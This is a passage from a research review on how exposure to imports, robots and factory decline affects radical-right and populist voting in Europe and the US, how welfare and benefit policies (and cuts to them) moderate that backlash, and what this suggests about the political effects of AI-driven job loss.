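| Voter with a degree | 5% | 30% | 65% | 0.255 | 0.051 |

The gap of 0.051 equals one standard deviation in *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research that covered 14 countries. There, a gap of that size raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. The effect was 1.3 points when the researchers replaced expert scores with workers' own views of whether technology would destroy jobs.

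Inkstick Media's *Italian Job Part II* (2022) quotes the 2021 article as finding a 2.8-point increase in the likelihood of voting for the radical right, on a baseline of 4.8 percent. Bocconi University, where the researchers work, gives 3.5 points for the gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. The 2.8 figure is probably the same estimate for a difference of one standard deviation, since the gap between those percentiles is usually about a third wider. Overall, highly exposed people were around 3 points more likely to vote for the radical right than people with little exposure. In northern France in 2002, where exposure was unusually unequal, the difference reached 6.5 points.

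Exposure to automation also raised support for the radical left, but only about a third as much as for the radical right. In the 2019 version, parties that favoured trade lost about 1.4 points on the left and another 1.4 on the right for each standard deviation of exposure, while the protectionist right gained 2.3. In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022), Piero Stanig said he suspected that the decline of trade unions partly explained why the reaction went to the right. He also warned against treating job loss as the only or main cause of radical right success.

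This measure's main weakness is that it depends heavily on education, age and sex. Men with little schooling may have moved to the right for reasons unrelated to robots, such as hostility to immigration, in the same years that robots spread. When the researchers added social class, basic values and views on gay rights to the model in 2019, the estimated effect fell by about a quarter but remained clear. The 2021 results also held after controlling for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status.

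### Factory decline in Austria

Bekhtiar studied the loss of factory jobs from all causes. He divided Austria into 158 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and followed them through the eight national elections from 1995 to 2019. He took the number of private-sector jobs in each zone from social security records. He used changes in the same industries in 11 other European countries as the instrument. He left out Germany because its economy is closely tied to Austria's.

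A 1 percent fall in factory employment raised the far right's vote by about 1 percent of its existing level. Where the far right had 20 percent of the vote, losing a tenth of the factory jobs would add around 2 percentage points. Without the instrumental variable, however, the estimated effect is less than a sixth as large and mostly too small to distinguish from zero.

Bekhtiar also traced where the votes went, measured as shares of everyone entitled to vote. A 10 percent fall in factory jobs had these effects:

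| | Change in share of all eligible voters |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats | −3.1 points |
| Conservatives | −0.9 points |
| Far right | +1.7 points |
| Other small parties | +0.8 points |
| Did not vote | +1.2 points |

He concludes that factory decline explains about 32 percent of the rise in the far right's vote between 1995 and 2019. Imports and robots contributed about equally, and immigration contributed somewhat more than factory decline did.

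The 32 percent needs careful reading because the far right's vote rose and fell over the period. Its parties won about 22 percent in 1995, 27 percent in 1999, 10 percent in 2002, 28 percent in 2008 and 16 percent in 2019, after a corruption scandal. Since the vote ended lower than it began, the "rise" can't be the simple difference between the two. Bekhtiar works with percentage changes from one election to the next. Their national average is positive, at roughly 8 percent, because a recovery from 10 to 15 percent counts as a 50 percent gain, while a drop from 26 to 16 percent counts as a loss of less than 40 percent. His evidence that areas losing factories moved further towards the far right is much stronger than his evidence for the exact share.

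### People who stop voting

The Austrian figures also show that some people responded to factory decline by not voting. In the United States, researchers found that local exposure to robots lowered turnout while exposure to Chinese imports did not. In an early version of their work, Yi Che and co-authors found that Chinese competition raised turnout. One possible reason for the difference is that American politicians have campaigned against Chinese imports for years, so angry voters had someone to vote for, while hardly anyone campaigned against robots.

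Surveys of individuals show a similar withdrawal from politics. People highly exposed to automation were about 6 percentage points less likely to vote in national elections, 7 points less likely to feel close to any party, and about 2 points less likely to protest. High incomes offset part of the effect.

Election results could understate how unhappy people are about automation, because those who abstain aren't counted as part of the backlash. Legislators can also ignore abstention more easily than a vote for a rival party. But people who have stopped voting could return if a party gave them a reason to.

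### How much of the populist surge?

A 2024 meta-analysis in the *British Journal of Political Science* covered 36 studies that used methods like these to test whether economic insecurity causes populist voting or attitudes. Most concerned Western Europe and North America, and the most common subject was competition from Chinese imports. All 36 reported at least one significant link, and the researchers noted a recurring estimate that economic insecurity accounted for about one third of recent populist surges.

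Of the 144 individual estimates, 96 showed a significant increase in populism, 41 showed no clear effect and 7 showed a significant decrease. Estimates were positive and significant more often for right-wing populism (65 percent) than for left-wing populism (40 percent). Results were more mixed for automation and imports than for cuts in public spending.

The researchers also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often than studies that find no effect. Without it, small, imprecise studies would miss the true effect in both directions, but here they mostly showed larger effects than the precise ones. Correcting for the bias reduced the average correlation between insecurity and populism from 0.058 to 0.016, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The link remained positive, but the researchers caution that the correlation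 measures statistical strength and can't be converted into votes.

Critics have good reasons to doubt the "one third". The figure recurs in individual papers but does not come from pooling them, so it has not been corrected for publication bias. It also depends on assuming that regional effects hold for the country as a whole, which the method cannot show. For example, Colantone and Stanig's figures imply that the radical right gains 1.32 points of the vote for every €100 of imports per worker. The average region's exposure was €80, which gives 1.1 points, about a fifth of the radical right's average vote. The share that trade explains nationally would be smaller if cheap imports made voters elsewhere a little more content, and larger if the radical right's campaign against trade won votes in places without factories.

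Yotam Margalit made a related objection in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019. He distinguished what tips an election from what explains why most of a party's supporters back it. Import competition may have tipped Wisconsin to Trump, but most of his voters there would have supported him anyway. Margalit argued that economic insecurity explains only a modest part of populist support, and that cultural concerns such as immigration matter more.

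Earlier reviews of survey research also found little sign that poor or unemployed people are especially likely to vote for populists. Defenders of the economic explanation answer that those surveys mostly compare people at one moment, while the effect comes from changes in economic security over time. They add that hostility to immigrants can result from economic decline, so treating culture as a rival explanation can hide part of the effect. These are reasonable replies to the surveys, but they don't support the specific figure of one third.

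In *Globalization and populism in Europe* (2021), Andreas Bergh and Anders Kärnä compared countries instead of regions. They found no positive association between an index of globalisation and the vote shares of populist parties in 33 European countries from 1980 to 2017. This is consistent with the regional studies, because trade can push Lombardy to the right of Calabria without making Italy more populist than a less open country, particularly if open economies also gain from trade or do more to compensate people who lose from it. But the result weakens any claim that globalisation is the main reason for the rise of populism across Europe.

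According to *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*, Alternative for Germany's vote share rose from 10.4 percent in 2021 to 20.8 percent in 2025, and that of Austria's Freedom Party rose from 16.2 percent in 2019 to 28.9 percent in 2024. These gains are several times larger than the estimated effects of imports or robots, so one third is best treated as an upper estimate of the share they explain.

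For forecasting, the size of the effect in votes is more useful than the share of a surge it explains.

| | Comparison | Extra radical right vote | As a proportion of its average vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colantone and Stanig, imports | Region at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th | 0.7 points | 14% |
| Anelli and colleagues (2019), robots | Regions one standard deviation apart | 1.8 points | 32% |
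| Anelli and colleagues (2021), robots | Person at the 75th percentile and one at the 25th | 3.5 points | about 70% |
| Bekhtiar, factory jobs | 10 percent larger fall in factory employment | 1.7 points of all eligible voters | 10% |

The last two columns lead to different forecasts. Most of these estimates come from years when the radical right had about 5 percent of the vote, and it now has 20 percent or more in several countries. If exposure adds a fixed number of points, a shock like Chinese import competition would still add less than one point to the radical right's vote in a hard-hit region. If exposure raises that vote by a fixed proportion, the gain in Germany would be about 3 points. The evidence doesn't settle which is right, but the proportional forecast may be too high, because a large party has already won over many of the voters who were easiest to persuade.

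### From factories to offices

The historical shocks were slow. Factory workers' share of Austria's population fell from 16.9 to 10.8 percent between 1975 and 2020, a decline of about 1 percent a year. Employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI has been falling faster, by around 3 percent a year, although AI probably explains only part of that.

Robots affected elections despite causing few direct job losses. The average European region in the 2019 study added 7.6 robots a year per 100,000 workers. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each additional robot in the United States reduced employment by about six workers. If the same held in Europe, robots would have eliminated fewer than 50 jobs a year per 100,000 workers, or about 1 percent of jobs over twenty years. AI could easily eliminate more. However, nobody has observed a shock five or ten times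 larger, so multiplying the old effect by five or ten would be guesswork. Voters might react more than proportionally to sudden mass dismissals, or governments might provide emergency support before the next election.

AI job losses would also differ from factory job losses in where they fall. Factory jobs made up about 41 percent of employment in Baden-Württemberg in the 1990s and about 4 percent in Calabria, so the shock fell heavily on particular places. When a plant closed, shops lost customers and house prices fell, which may be why pensioners and public employees moved to the right along with factory workers. Office work is more common in large cities, where a dismissed payroll clerk has more potential employers and her neighbours may hardly notice that she lost her job. Whole communities would therefore react less strongly, unless AI reduces office work in many occupations at once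 and city-centre businesses suffer too.

A more evenly spread shock would also be harder to measure. If two regions had the same share of clerks, their exposure to AI would be identical, and a shift-share comparison would show no effect even if voters in both were furious. Researchers studying AI will need to compare occupations or individuals, as Anelli and colleagues did with robots. Even then, their estimates would miss a reaction shared by the whole country.

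The costs and gains of AI may also fall in different countries. Italo Colantone told Bocconi University that he was more optimistic about robots than about imports, because firms that buy robots tend to be growing and their profits can pay for redistribution. Some of the profit from AI goes to the companies that sell the models, most of them American, so a European government might have to support displaced workers without being able to tax all of the gains.

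The people hurt by AI are also likely to be better educated than those hurt by robots, who were mostly men with little or moderate schooling and already more inclined than other voters to support the radical right. AI mostly affects office workers, many of them women and graduates. Women in the 2019 study were nearly 2 percentage points less likely than men of the same age and education to vote for the radical right, and students were the only group in Colantone and Stanig's survey data for whom import competition had no clear effect. Anelli and colleagues found in 2019 that regional investment in computers and communications equipment had no significant effect on voting, even though robots did.

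Graduates don't seem immune to a move to the right, even if the evidence above might suggest a weaker one. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* uses a 2022 survey and reports that higher-educated people who feel threatened by technology are more likely to support right-wing populist parties and less likely to support the left. The survey measures feelings, though, and people who already distrust the direction of society may be more likely to feel threatened. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* also finds a link between AI exposure and radical right support across 26 European countries. Both results are correlations, and neither study uses the past job shares and instruments based on foreign data that make the factory evidence persuasive.

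## Do generous welfare states see less backlash?

Researchers can only test whether better benefits would have softened the reaction to imports and robots by comparing countries, or by following countries as their benefits change. The results support a narrow version of the compensation hypothesis, in which people who have lost a job are less likely to vote for the radical right where unemployment benefits are generous. The evidence is weak for people who still have a job but feel threatened, and some of it suggests the opposite effect. This is a problem for forecasts about AI, because firms have so far cut hiring more than they have cut existing jobs.

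### People without work

Duane Swank and Hans-Georg Betz began this line of research in 2003, using Western European elections from 1981 to 1998. They measured how universal each welfare state was, meaning how far its benefits reached everyone rather than particular groups. According to Ennser-Jedenastik and Köppl-Turyna's *Cushion or Catalyst?* (2018), the study found that more trade and freer movement of capital were associated with a larger radical right vote only where social protection was weak. Swank and Betz's *Globalization, Institutions of Social Solidarity, and Radical Right-Wing Populism in Western Europe* (2018) repeated the analysis for 16 countries up to 2015. Universal welfare states again had smaller radical right votes, and immigration raised that vote less in those countries. Strict dismissal laws and centralised unions were also associated with a weaker reaction to globalisation.

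In *Risks, costs and labour markets*, Halikiopoulou and Vlandas (2016) distinguished dismissal rules, which lower the risk of losing a job, from benefits, which lower the cost of losing it. They studied three European Parliament elections in all EU countries and found that high unemployment predicted a larger far right vote only where either benefits or dismissal rules were weak. If that is right, strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in the other, and Denmark's combination of long-lasting benefits and fairly easy dismissal offers less protection against backlash than the compensation hypothesis suggests.

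In *Welfare state policies and far right party support*, the same two political scientists, Vlandas and Halikiopoulou, then asked which policies reassure which people. They matched each group of voters with the policy meant for it, using seven waves of the European Social Survey, which covers attitudes and votes in many countries every two years. Their sample included 19 far right parties in 14 countries from 2002 onwards.

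| Group | Policy | Far right voting as the policy becomes more generous |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Share of pay that unemployment benefit replaces | Falls from almost 25% to about the same level as among employed people |
| Pensioners | Share of pay that pensions replace | Falls from about 27%, while other people stay near 25% |
| Disabled and long-term sick people | Share of pay that sickness benefit replaces | Falls until the gap with other people closes |
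| People with children | Family spending | Higher than among childless people until spending reaches about 0.8% of national income, then lower |
| Permanent employees | Strictness of dismissal law | Falls, and falls among temporary workers too |
| Low-paid workers | Minimum wage | Lower where one exists, as it is among better-paid workers |

The result for unemployed people is the most relevant to AI job loss. Where benefits were lowest, an unemployed voter had almost a 25 percent chance of voting for the far right, compared with less than 15 percent for an employed voter. Where benefits were highest, their chances were indistinguishable.

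The national effect is small, however, because few voters are unemployed. If they make up one voter in twenty, closing a 10-point gap lowers the far right's national vote by half a point. If AI raised that share to three in twenty, the same benefits would lower it by 1.5 points. For a larger effect, benefits would also have to change how employed people vote. Vlandas and Halikiopoulou found that generous unemployment benefits were associated with less far right voting in the electorate as a whole, but they left the effect on employed people who fear dismissal to future research.

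### Cash, training and cuts

The largest estimates of cushioning come from Foster and Frieden's *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*. The study covers 189 elections in 17 Western European countries between 1990 and 2017, including 72 for the European Parliament. Its outcome is the vote share of all populist parties, including left-wing ones and Italy's Five Star Movement, and it averaged 10.2 percent. Foster and Frieden measured generosity by spending as a share of national income.

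Countries that spent one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more on labour market programmes had a predicted populist vote of 7.2 percent instead of 10.5 percent. Higher spending also seemed to narrow the gap in the populist vote between countries losing factory jobs at the average rate and those losing them one standard deviation faster.

| Labour market spending | Extra populist vote where factory decline is faster |
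|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 10.9 points |
| Average | 6.3 points |
| One standard deviation above average | 1.8 points |

Passive spending, meaning cash support such as unemployment benefits, was associated with fewer votes for populists on both left and right. Active spending on training and job search had no clear relationship with election results. Foster and Frieden suggest that training mainly helps young people in places with job vacancies and does little for older workers whose factories have closed.

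Total cash benefits, which are largely pensions, had no clear relationship with the populist vote either. Foster and Frieden write that all four of their spending measures weakened the effect of factory decline, but their own estimates show that the more a country paid out in total cash benefits, the more strongly factory decline was associated with populist voting. This evidence therefore gives little support to forecasts that rank countries by total social spending.

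They also analysed about 140,000 survey answers from 16 countries, leaving out Britain because of its electoral system. If a country raised labour market spending by 25 percent and unemployment stayed the same, an average voter's chance of supporting a populist party would fall from 13 to 7 percent. The increase would cost about 0.6 percent of national income, since spending averaged 2.3 percent.

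Six points is probably far too much to credit to the benefits themselves. It is almost nine times the 0.7 points that Colantone and Stanig found between regions with high and low exposure to Chinese imports. If benefits work by making up for economic losses, they can't remove many more votes than those losses added. The six-point figure covers populist parties of every kind, while the 0.7 covers only the radical right, and people lose jobs for reasons other than trade, but these differences are unlikely to explain an almost ninefold difference. More likely, countries that spend heavily on unemployed people also differ in other ways that hold populists back. Foster and Frieden themselves warn against strong causal claims.

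To test something close to Pierson's argument about cuts, Foster and Frieden divided each country's spending by its unemployment rate and tracked the change since 1995. A 20 percent cut by this measure was associated with a six or seven point higher chance of voting populist. The link was stronger among people who had been out of work for at least three months and those who found it very difficult to live on their income. Cuts had no clear relationship with voting for right-wing populists, except among people in the worst financial difficulty. The link with left-wing populist voting was stronger, though still uncertain. Comparisons between countries suggest that cuts produce anger, but not that this anger mostly goes to the radical right. Studies of particular cuts within Sweden and Britain offer a better test.

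### People who still have jobs

In 2019, Jane Gingrich tested whether early retirement, public services or strict dismissal laws weakened the tendency of workers in routine jobs to vote for the radical right. These workers are much like those AI threatens. She used 20 survey waves and scored each person's job by how routine its tasks were. None of the three policies weakened the tendency, and routine workers were more likely to vote for the radical right where governments spent more on services.

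*Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, a short summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, gives her explanation that automation threatens both people's income and their status. Losing income moves voters to the left, while losing status moves them to the populist right, and benefits do little about lost status. Kurer reaches a similar conclusion.

Later research tested for differences between occupations that Gingrich's averages could have masked. It used European Social Survey interviews with permanent employees in 14 European countries between 2014 and 2018. Spending on unemployment benefits per unemployed person made no difference to radical right voting, however risky the occupation. That does not contradict the results for unemployed people, because everyone in this sample had a job.

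Professionals, technicians, cleaners and labourers were more likely to vote for the radical right where active labour market spending was higher. Craft workers, machine operators, service workers and clerks did not show this pattern. Neither training programmes nor dismissal laws had a clear effect on how clerks voted, including payroll clerks, whose jobs AI might take.

Dismissal laws had mixed effects on other workers. Strict rules were associated with less radical right voting among professionals and people whose skills transfer easily, but with more among people in the most routine low-skilled jobs, such as cleaning. The predicted radical right vote of highly specialised workers, such as drivers, also fell as the rules became stricter, but by less than that of other workers, so the gap between them widened.

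The proposed explanation is that radical right parties divide society into people who produce wealth and people who live off them. Training programmes employ officials and serve unemployed people, immigrants and newcomers to the labour market, all of whom these parties attack. Dismissal laws need no large budget and protect people already in work, so workers who rely on these laws may vote for the party that promises to keep them. Survey answers fit this explanation to some extent, as radical right voters were twice as likely as other wage earners to strongly oppose moving money from unemployment benefits to education for the unemployed.

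This explanation is plausible, but with only 14 countries, one or two like Denmark could also produce the upward slope. Denmark spends heavily on active labor market policy, and the Danish People's Party won 21 percent of the vote there in 2015.

### Generosity and immigration

Benefits may calm the people who need them but irritate the people who pay for them. Ennser-Jedenastik and Köppl-Turyna tested this on 14,680 people from the 2014 and 2016 waves of the European Social Survey, including some from Poland, Hungary and other eastern countries. They measured party support by which party people felt closest to, not how they had voted, and compared the populist right with social democrats. One of their measures of generosity was how far taxes and benefits reduce income inequality.

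Suppose taxes and benefits cut inequality by 30 percent in one country and by 45 percent in another. The estimates imply that, for someone who gets by on her income, the odds of feeling close to the populist right instead of the social democrats are about 2.3 times as high in the more generous country. For someone who finds it difficult to get by, the odds are about a third lower there. Most voters are closer to the first situation.

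The reversal depends on how one defines vulnerability. Among people in the bottom 30 percent of incomes, welfare generosity was still associated with slightly more support for the populist right, though the increase was much smaller than among better-off people. The researchers also warn that their finding of higher support in generous countries is based on only a few countries.

They attribute the pattern to welfare chauvinism, the wish to reserve benefits for natives. Where taxes pay for generous benefits, newcomers seem to cost more, and immigration affects people's votes more. The populist right attracted mainly strong opponents of immigration in countries with low redistribution, but it also attracted people with more moderate views where redistribution was high. Swank and Betz found the opposite, that universal welfare states weaken the link between immigration and the radical right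 vote, although they studied whole countries over three decades rather than individuals in two survey years.

An AI shock could produce both effects. More people would need benefits and feel protected by them, while people still working would pay higher taxes and might ask who was receiving the money.

### What about fifteen countries can show

Some of these disagreements come from measurement. Spending rises with unemployment even if benefits become no more generous. Suppose one country spends 2 percent of national income on unemployment benefits and has 10 percent unemployment, while another spends 1.5 percent and has 5 percent unemployment. The first spends more overall, but the second spends 50 percent more per unemployed person. Replacement rates avoid this problem but ignore people who don't qualify for benefits. When Vlandas and Halikiopoulou combined the replacement rate with the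 share of workers covered, the calming effect became clearer, which suggests that systems that leave out new graduates will calm backlash less.

A more serious problem is the number of countries. A survey may include 140,000 people, but all the Swedes among them live under the same Swedish rules, so interviewing another thousand Swedes reveals almost nothing more about the effect of Swedish benefits. Repeated elections help less than they seem to for the same reason. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases they are worth:

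effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 189 elections (n), about 11 per country (m) and a correlation of 0.5 between elections in the same country (r), the data carry about as much information as 31 independent elections. Foster and Frieden calculated their margins of error as if different years in the same country were independent, so the true margins are probably wider.

Small samples also skew the results that researchers report. Suppose generosity does reduce the radical right vote, and the true correlation is −0.3. A study of 15 countries would have only about a one in five chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of statistical significance. The sample correlation would have to be stronger than −0.51 to pass that threshold, so any study that detected the effect would exaggerate its size. Several honest studies of the same moderate effect could easily produce one large, significant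 correlation and a few insignificant ones.

Countries also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of benefits. Sweden has generous benefits, but it also has high trust, strong unions, many refugees and proportional elections, and fifteen cases aren't enough to separate the effects of each. Foster and Frieden partly dealt with this by also studying changes within each country, which controls for permanent differences between countries. Increases in labour market spending still went with a smaller populist vote. But this method can't separate the effects of things that change at the same time. After 2010, governments in southern Europe cut benefits while unemployment rose sharply and voters punished the established parties, and the data can't show how much of the anger was about the cuts.

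Politics also affects benefits. A government may raise spending because the radical right is gaining or because layoffs have begun, and either would make generosity look useless or harmful. In Austria, the Freedom Party helped create an early retirement scheme for people with long careers while it was in government, and it opposed shortening unemployment benefits for workers with long contribution records. Its success made parts of the Austrian welfare state more generous. Generosity can also look more protective than it is, because countries with many left-wing voters tend to build larger welfare states and may have fewer potential radical right voters to begin with.

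The comparison between unemployed and employed people is least affected by these problems. Both groups live in the same country, with the same parties, immigration and electoral system, so anything that affects all voters equally cancels out. The gap between them can still be compared across only 14 countries, but it is stronger evidence than a ranking of countries by their total radical right vote.

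### Sweden, Denmark and Austria

That ranking is hard to reconcile with the compensation hypothesis. Lane Kenworthy's *The right-wing populist challenge* notes that in 2016, after Brexit and Trump's first victory, a thin welfare state seemed a natural explanation for the rise of the populist right. A decade later, right-wing populists were also strong in the Nordic countries, Austria, the Netherlands and France, which all have generous or interventionist states. Ennser-Jedenastik and Köppl-Turyna observed the same pattern in 2018, when the radical right was strong in Austria, Denmark, Belgium and France and weak in Ireland, Spain and Portugal.

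| | Esping-Andersen's generosity score, about 1980 | Radical right vote in a national election |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 39.1 | 20.5% (2022) |
| Denmark | 38.1 | 14.4% for three parties (2022) |
| Austria | 31.1 | 28.9% (2024) |
| Germany | 27.7 | 20.8% (2025) |
| Britain | 23.4 | 14.3% (2024) |
| Portugal | not scored | 22.8% (2025) |

The table does not refute the hypothesis, because Foster and Frieden claim only that populists do worse in generous countries than they otherwise would. Sweden's radical right might be even stronger without the country's benefits. But the table does count against bolder claims. Halikiopoulou and Vlandas argue in *How welfare state policies prevent the insecure from voting far right* that such policies stop the far right from reaching beyond its secure voting base. The Sweden Democrats grew from 5.7 percent of the vote in 2010 to 20.5 percent in 2022, far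 beyond any base they started with.

Defenders can also point to benefit cuts, since a high score from 1980 is weak evidence of what people receive now. Across the EU, a single worker on average pay, unemployed for 18 months, received around 43 percent of their previous earnings in 2001 and 31 percent in 2018. In 2010 Denmark decided to cut the maximum duration of unemployment benefit from four years to two, and five years later the Danish People's Party had its best result.

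Benefit cuts don't explain why the Danish People's Party later fell to 8.7 percent in 2019 and 2.6 percent in 2022, since benefits still lasted two years. By 2022 the Social Democrats had adopted a strict line on immigration, and a new rival, the Denmark Democrats, had won 8.1 percent. In Portugal, the radical right party Chega rose from 1.3 percent in 2019 to 22.8 percent in 2025, while the country's welfare regime hardly changed. Such fast shifts probably depend more on what parties offer than on welfare institutions.

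### Regime type and the direction of the reaction

Regime type may be a better guide to what angry voters want. *The varying logics for supporting populist right-wing welfare politics* (Loxbo, 2022) compared seven conservative welfare states with four social democratic ones, using surveys of almost 98,000 voters between 2002 and 2018. Loxbo scored radical right manifestos by whether they combined hostility to immigrants with promises to expand or cut the welfare state, then examined which promises attracted which voters.

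| | Conservative regimes | Social democratic regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Economically exposed voters | More likely to back radical right parties that promise to expand benefits | More likely to back those that promise to cut them |
| Voters sceptical of immigration | More likely to back those that would partly dismantle the welfare state | More likely to back those that would preserve it, especially when immigration is high |

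The Nordic result for exposed voters looks odd, since they rely most on benefits. Loxbo had predicted it, arguing that these voters are relatively secure compared with immigrants and mainly fear that newcomers will threaten what they have. They may assume that promised cuts would fall on other people. Manifesto scores don't measure whether these voters would accept cuts to their own benefits, and the data from the four Nordic countries cover only a handful of parties.

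These results suggest that a radical right party in Germany or Austria could win over workers threatened by AI if it promised better support for people with long careers, while one in Sweden or Denmark would gain more by promising to defend existing benefits against immigrants. Both would be forms of backlash to AI that hardly mention it. None of these studies measured demands to restrict a technology, so they can't show whether generous benefits make voters less worried about AI itself. Opinion surveys address that question more directly.

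A country's type of welfare state is little help in predicting the size of its backlash. The radical right is strong in some countries and weak in others of the same type, and its vote can multiply within a few years while institutions stay the same. Cash benefits for unemployed people probably reduce backlash among recipients, by perhaps half a percentage point of the national vote at ordinary unemployment rates and more in a wave of layoffs. In this research, no welfare policy reliably reduces backlash among employed people worried about their status. Retraining, the remedy governments offer most often, has the poorest record with radical right voters.

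These comparisons also leave out the widest difference between welfare regimes. Loxbo excluded the liberal type because Western Europe has only two examples, Britain and Ireland, and Foster and Frieden included Britain only through its European Parliament elections. None of the samples include the United States, Canada or Australia. The prediction that less generous benefits would make the reaction to AI job loss stronger in the United States than in Europe is therefore still mostly theoretical.

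## Places where support for displaced workers was given or cut

Studies within a single country give firmer evidence than comparisons between countries, because the welfare regime, parties and electoral system stay the same while a policy changes for only some people. These studies suggest that cutting support moves roughly 1 to 6 percentage points of the vote to populist and radical right parties, and that extra support wins back fewer votes. But the cuts involved far more money than the extra support, which may explain much of the difference.

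Many of these studies use difference-in-differences. For example, in *The electoral consequences of compensation for globalization*, Rickard (2023) compared French departments exposed to import competition. Between the presidential elections of 2007 and 2012, the National Front (now the Rassemblement National) gained about 7.9 points in departments that received no extra European aid for dismissed workers and about 7.5 points in those that did. The estimated effect of the aid is the difference between the two gains, or −0.4 points. This estimate is valid only if support for the party would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the aid, an assumption researchers check by looking at earlier elections.

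### Benefit cuts in Britain and Sweden

After 2010, Britain's Conservative-led government cut spending on welfare and social protection by about 16 percent per person in real terms. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer 2019) used a forecast of what the reforms would cost each district, based on how many people there had claimed each benefit beforehand. The forecast loss averaged £447 a year per working-age adult and ranged from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool.

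Support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU, grew faster in the districts that lost more from the cuts. Fetzer estimates that the cuts raised UKIP's vote share by an average of 6.5 percentage points in local elections, 3.8 in general elections and 3.5 in European elections. The local gain is about 1.5 points for every £100 lost.

He also estimates that without austerity the Leave vote in the 2016 referendum would have been at least 6 points lower. Leave won with 51.9 percent, so Remain would have won even if the true effect were only a third of that size. However, the estimate depends on UKIP votes translating reliably into Leave votes. It also compares real districts with a hypothetical one that lost nothing, although even the least affected district lost £177 per adult.

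The poorest districts lost the most from the cuts, and they might have turned to UKIP anyway. Fetzer therefore also used a survey that followed about 40,000 households from year to year. People became more likely to support UKIP, and to say that officials didn't care about them, after they were affected by cuts such as the "bedroom tax", which reduced housing benefit for social tenants with a spare room. Results were mixed for a cut to child benefit, which fell on better-off families.

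UKIP promised to abolish the bedroom tax, which would restore benefits some voters had lost, and the Leave campaign told those voters that EU immigration was to blame for hospital closures.

In Sweden, a centre-right coalition that took office in 2006 cut taxes and tightened public spending. According to *Economic Losers and Political Winners* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2018), its reforms widened the income gap between "insiders" with stable jobs and "outsiders" without them. The 2008 financial crisis then doubled the risk of job loss for "vulnerable insiders" relative to secure ones. Vulnerable insiders had stable jobs at higher risk of automation (The Intercept, 2018), which makes them the closest match in these studies to office workers facing AI.

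The Sweden Democrats gained most where outsiders' incomes fell furthest behind. ProMarket reports that outsiders and vulnerable insiders made up about half of Swedish adults, more than 60 percent of the party's local politicians, and only 30 percent of local politicians in other parties.

This evidence is weaker than Fetzer's. In a later version of the paper, Dal Bó and colleagues (2019) call the link between economic losses and the party's rise descriptive. They suggest that economic anxiety reduced trust in institutions among people who already opposed immigration, so the losses may have mobilised existing hostility. The Swedish case also shows that a cut can be relative. If workers get a tax cut and unemployment benefits stay the same, unemployed people become poorer relative to workers.

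### Shared services in Italy

In 2010, Silvio Berlusconi's government ordered municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents, or 3,000 in mountain areas, to run ten basic services jointly with their neighbours. These included waste collection, local police and population registers. *Geographies of discontent* (Cremaschi, Rettl and colleagues, 2024) compared national election results from 2001 to 2018 in the 5,174 affected municipalities with those in 2,790 others.

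The reform raised the far right's vote share by 1.5 points, from an average of 17.6 percent, although it involved no dismissals or cuts to benefit payments. Parties that favour redistribution lost 2.2 points, and Berlusconi's own party did not clearly lose votes. A safer estimate of the far right's gain is 0.9 points, in both 2013 and 2018. It comes from mountain areas, the only areas where voting in affected and unaffected places moved in parallel before the reform. Elsewhere the effect appeared only in 2018, after the government's deadline for merging all ten services.

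Cremaschi and colleagues found more concern about immigration in affected municipalities, while far-right parties increasingly blamed immigrants for strained services. They argue that because a party can't easily promise to keep immigrants from using rubbish collection or local buses, promising to keep them out of the country becomes more attractive. Fregoni and Leonardi, in *A map of discontent*, also linked hospital closures to higher populist votes in three Italian elections, after accounting for economic shocks.

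The British and Swedish studies each concentrate on one right-wing party, so they can't show whether cuts favour the right over the left. The Italian study compares both sides, and the right gained. But Foster and Frieden's cross-country comparison linked cuts more strongly to left-wing populists, so the effect probably also depends on which parties voters can choose from.

### Aid for workers and regions

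In the United States, the Labor Department decided which groups of workers qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Yotam Margalit compared applications to the programme with county election results. *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a news report on his study, gives a total of 22,287 applications between 1996 and 2004, covering 2.1 million workers in about half of US counties.

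Voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, especially when firms had moved work abroad. They punished it less where the government had certified more of the affected workers for aid. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Margalit's estimate that trade-related job losses reduced the incumbent's vote share by about 0.2 points nationally in 2004, so the aid can have reduced the loss by only a fraction of a point.

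Certification was not random, and places with well-organised workers may have been better at getting it. Those places may also have voted differently for other reasons. Bisbee combined the same kind of applications with a survey that followed individual voters, and found that exposure to trade-related layoffs made people more protectionist but hardly changed how they voted in 2012, 2016 or 2020. If layoffs changed few votes, aid could not have won many back.

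Rickard's French study is about the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which the EU set up in 2006 partly to make voters more accepting of open trade. The fund paid for job-search help, training and business start-ups on top of national support. It was well publicised, as officials put leaflets on workplace notice boards and at least one newspaper covered every case Rickard studied.

The aid's average effect on the National Front's vote share, −0.4 points, is indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from about −1.4 to +0.6. Other versions of the analysis found reductions of up to 1.5 points, in large towns or where the aid was most generous. A survey of individual voters showed no effect. In Denmark, the estimated loss for the Danish People's Party was also about 0.4 points and equally uncertain.

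Aid to whole areas seems to have done more to reduce populist voting. EU regional funds give much more to some parts of Italy than to others, so neighbouring towns can receive very different amounts. Albanese, Barone and de Blasio (2022), in *Populist voting and losers' discontent*, compared municipalities on either side of the border that determines eligibility. In the 2013 general election, the populist vote was lower on the better-funded side by about 9 percent of its average level (not 9 percentage points).

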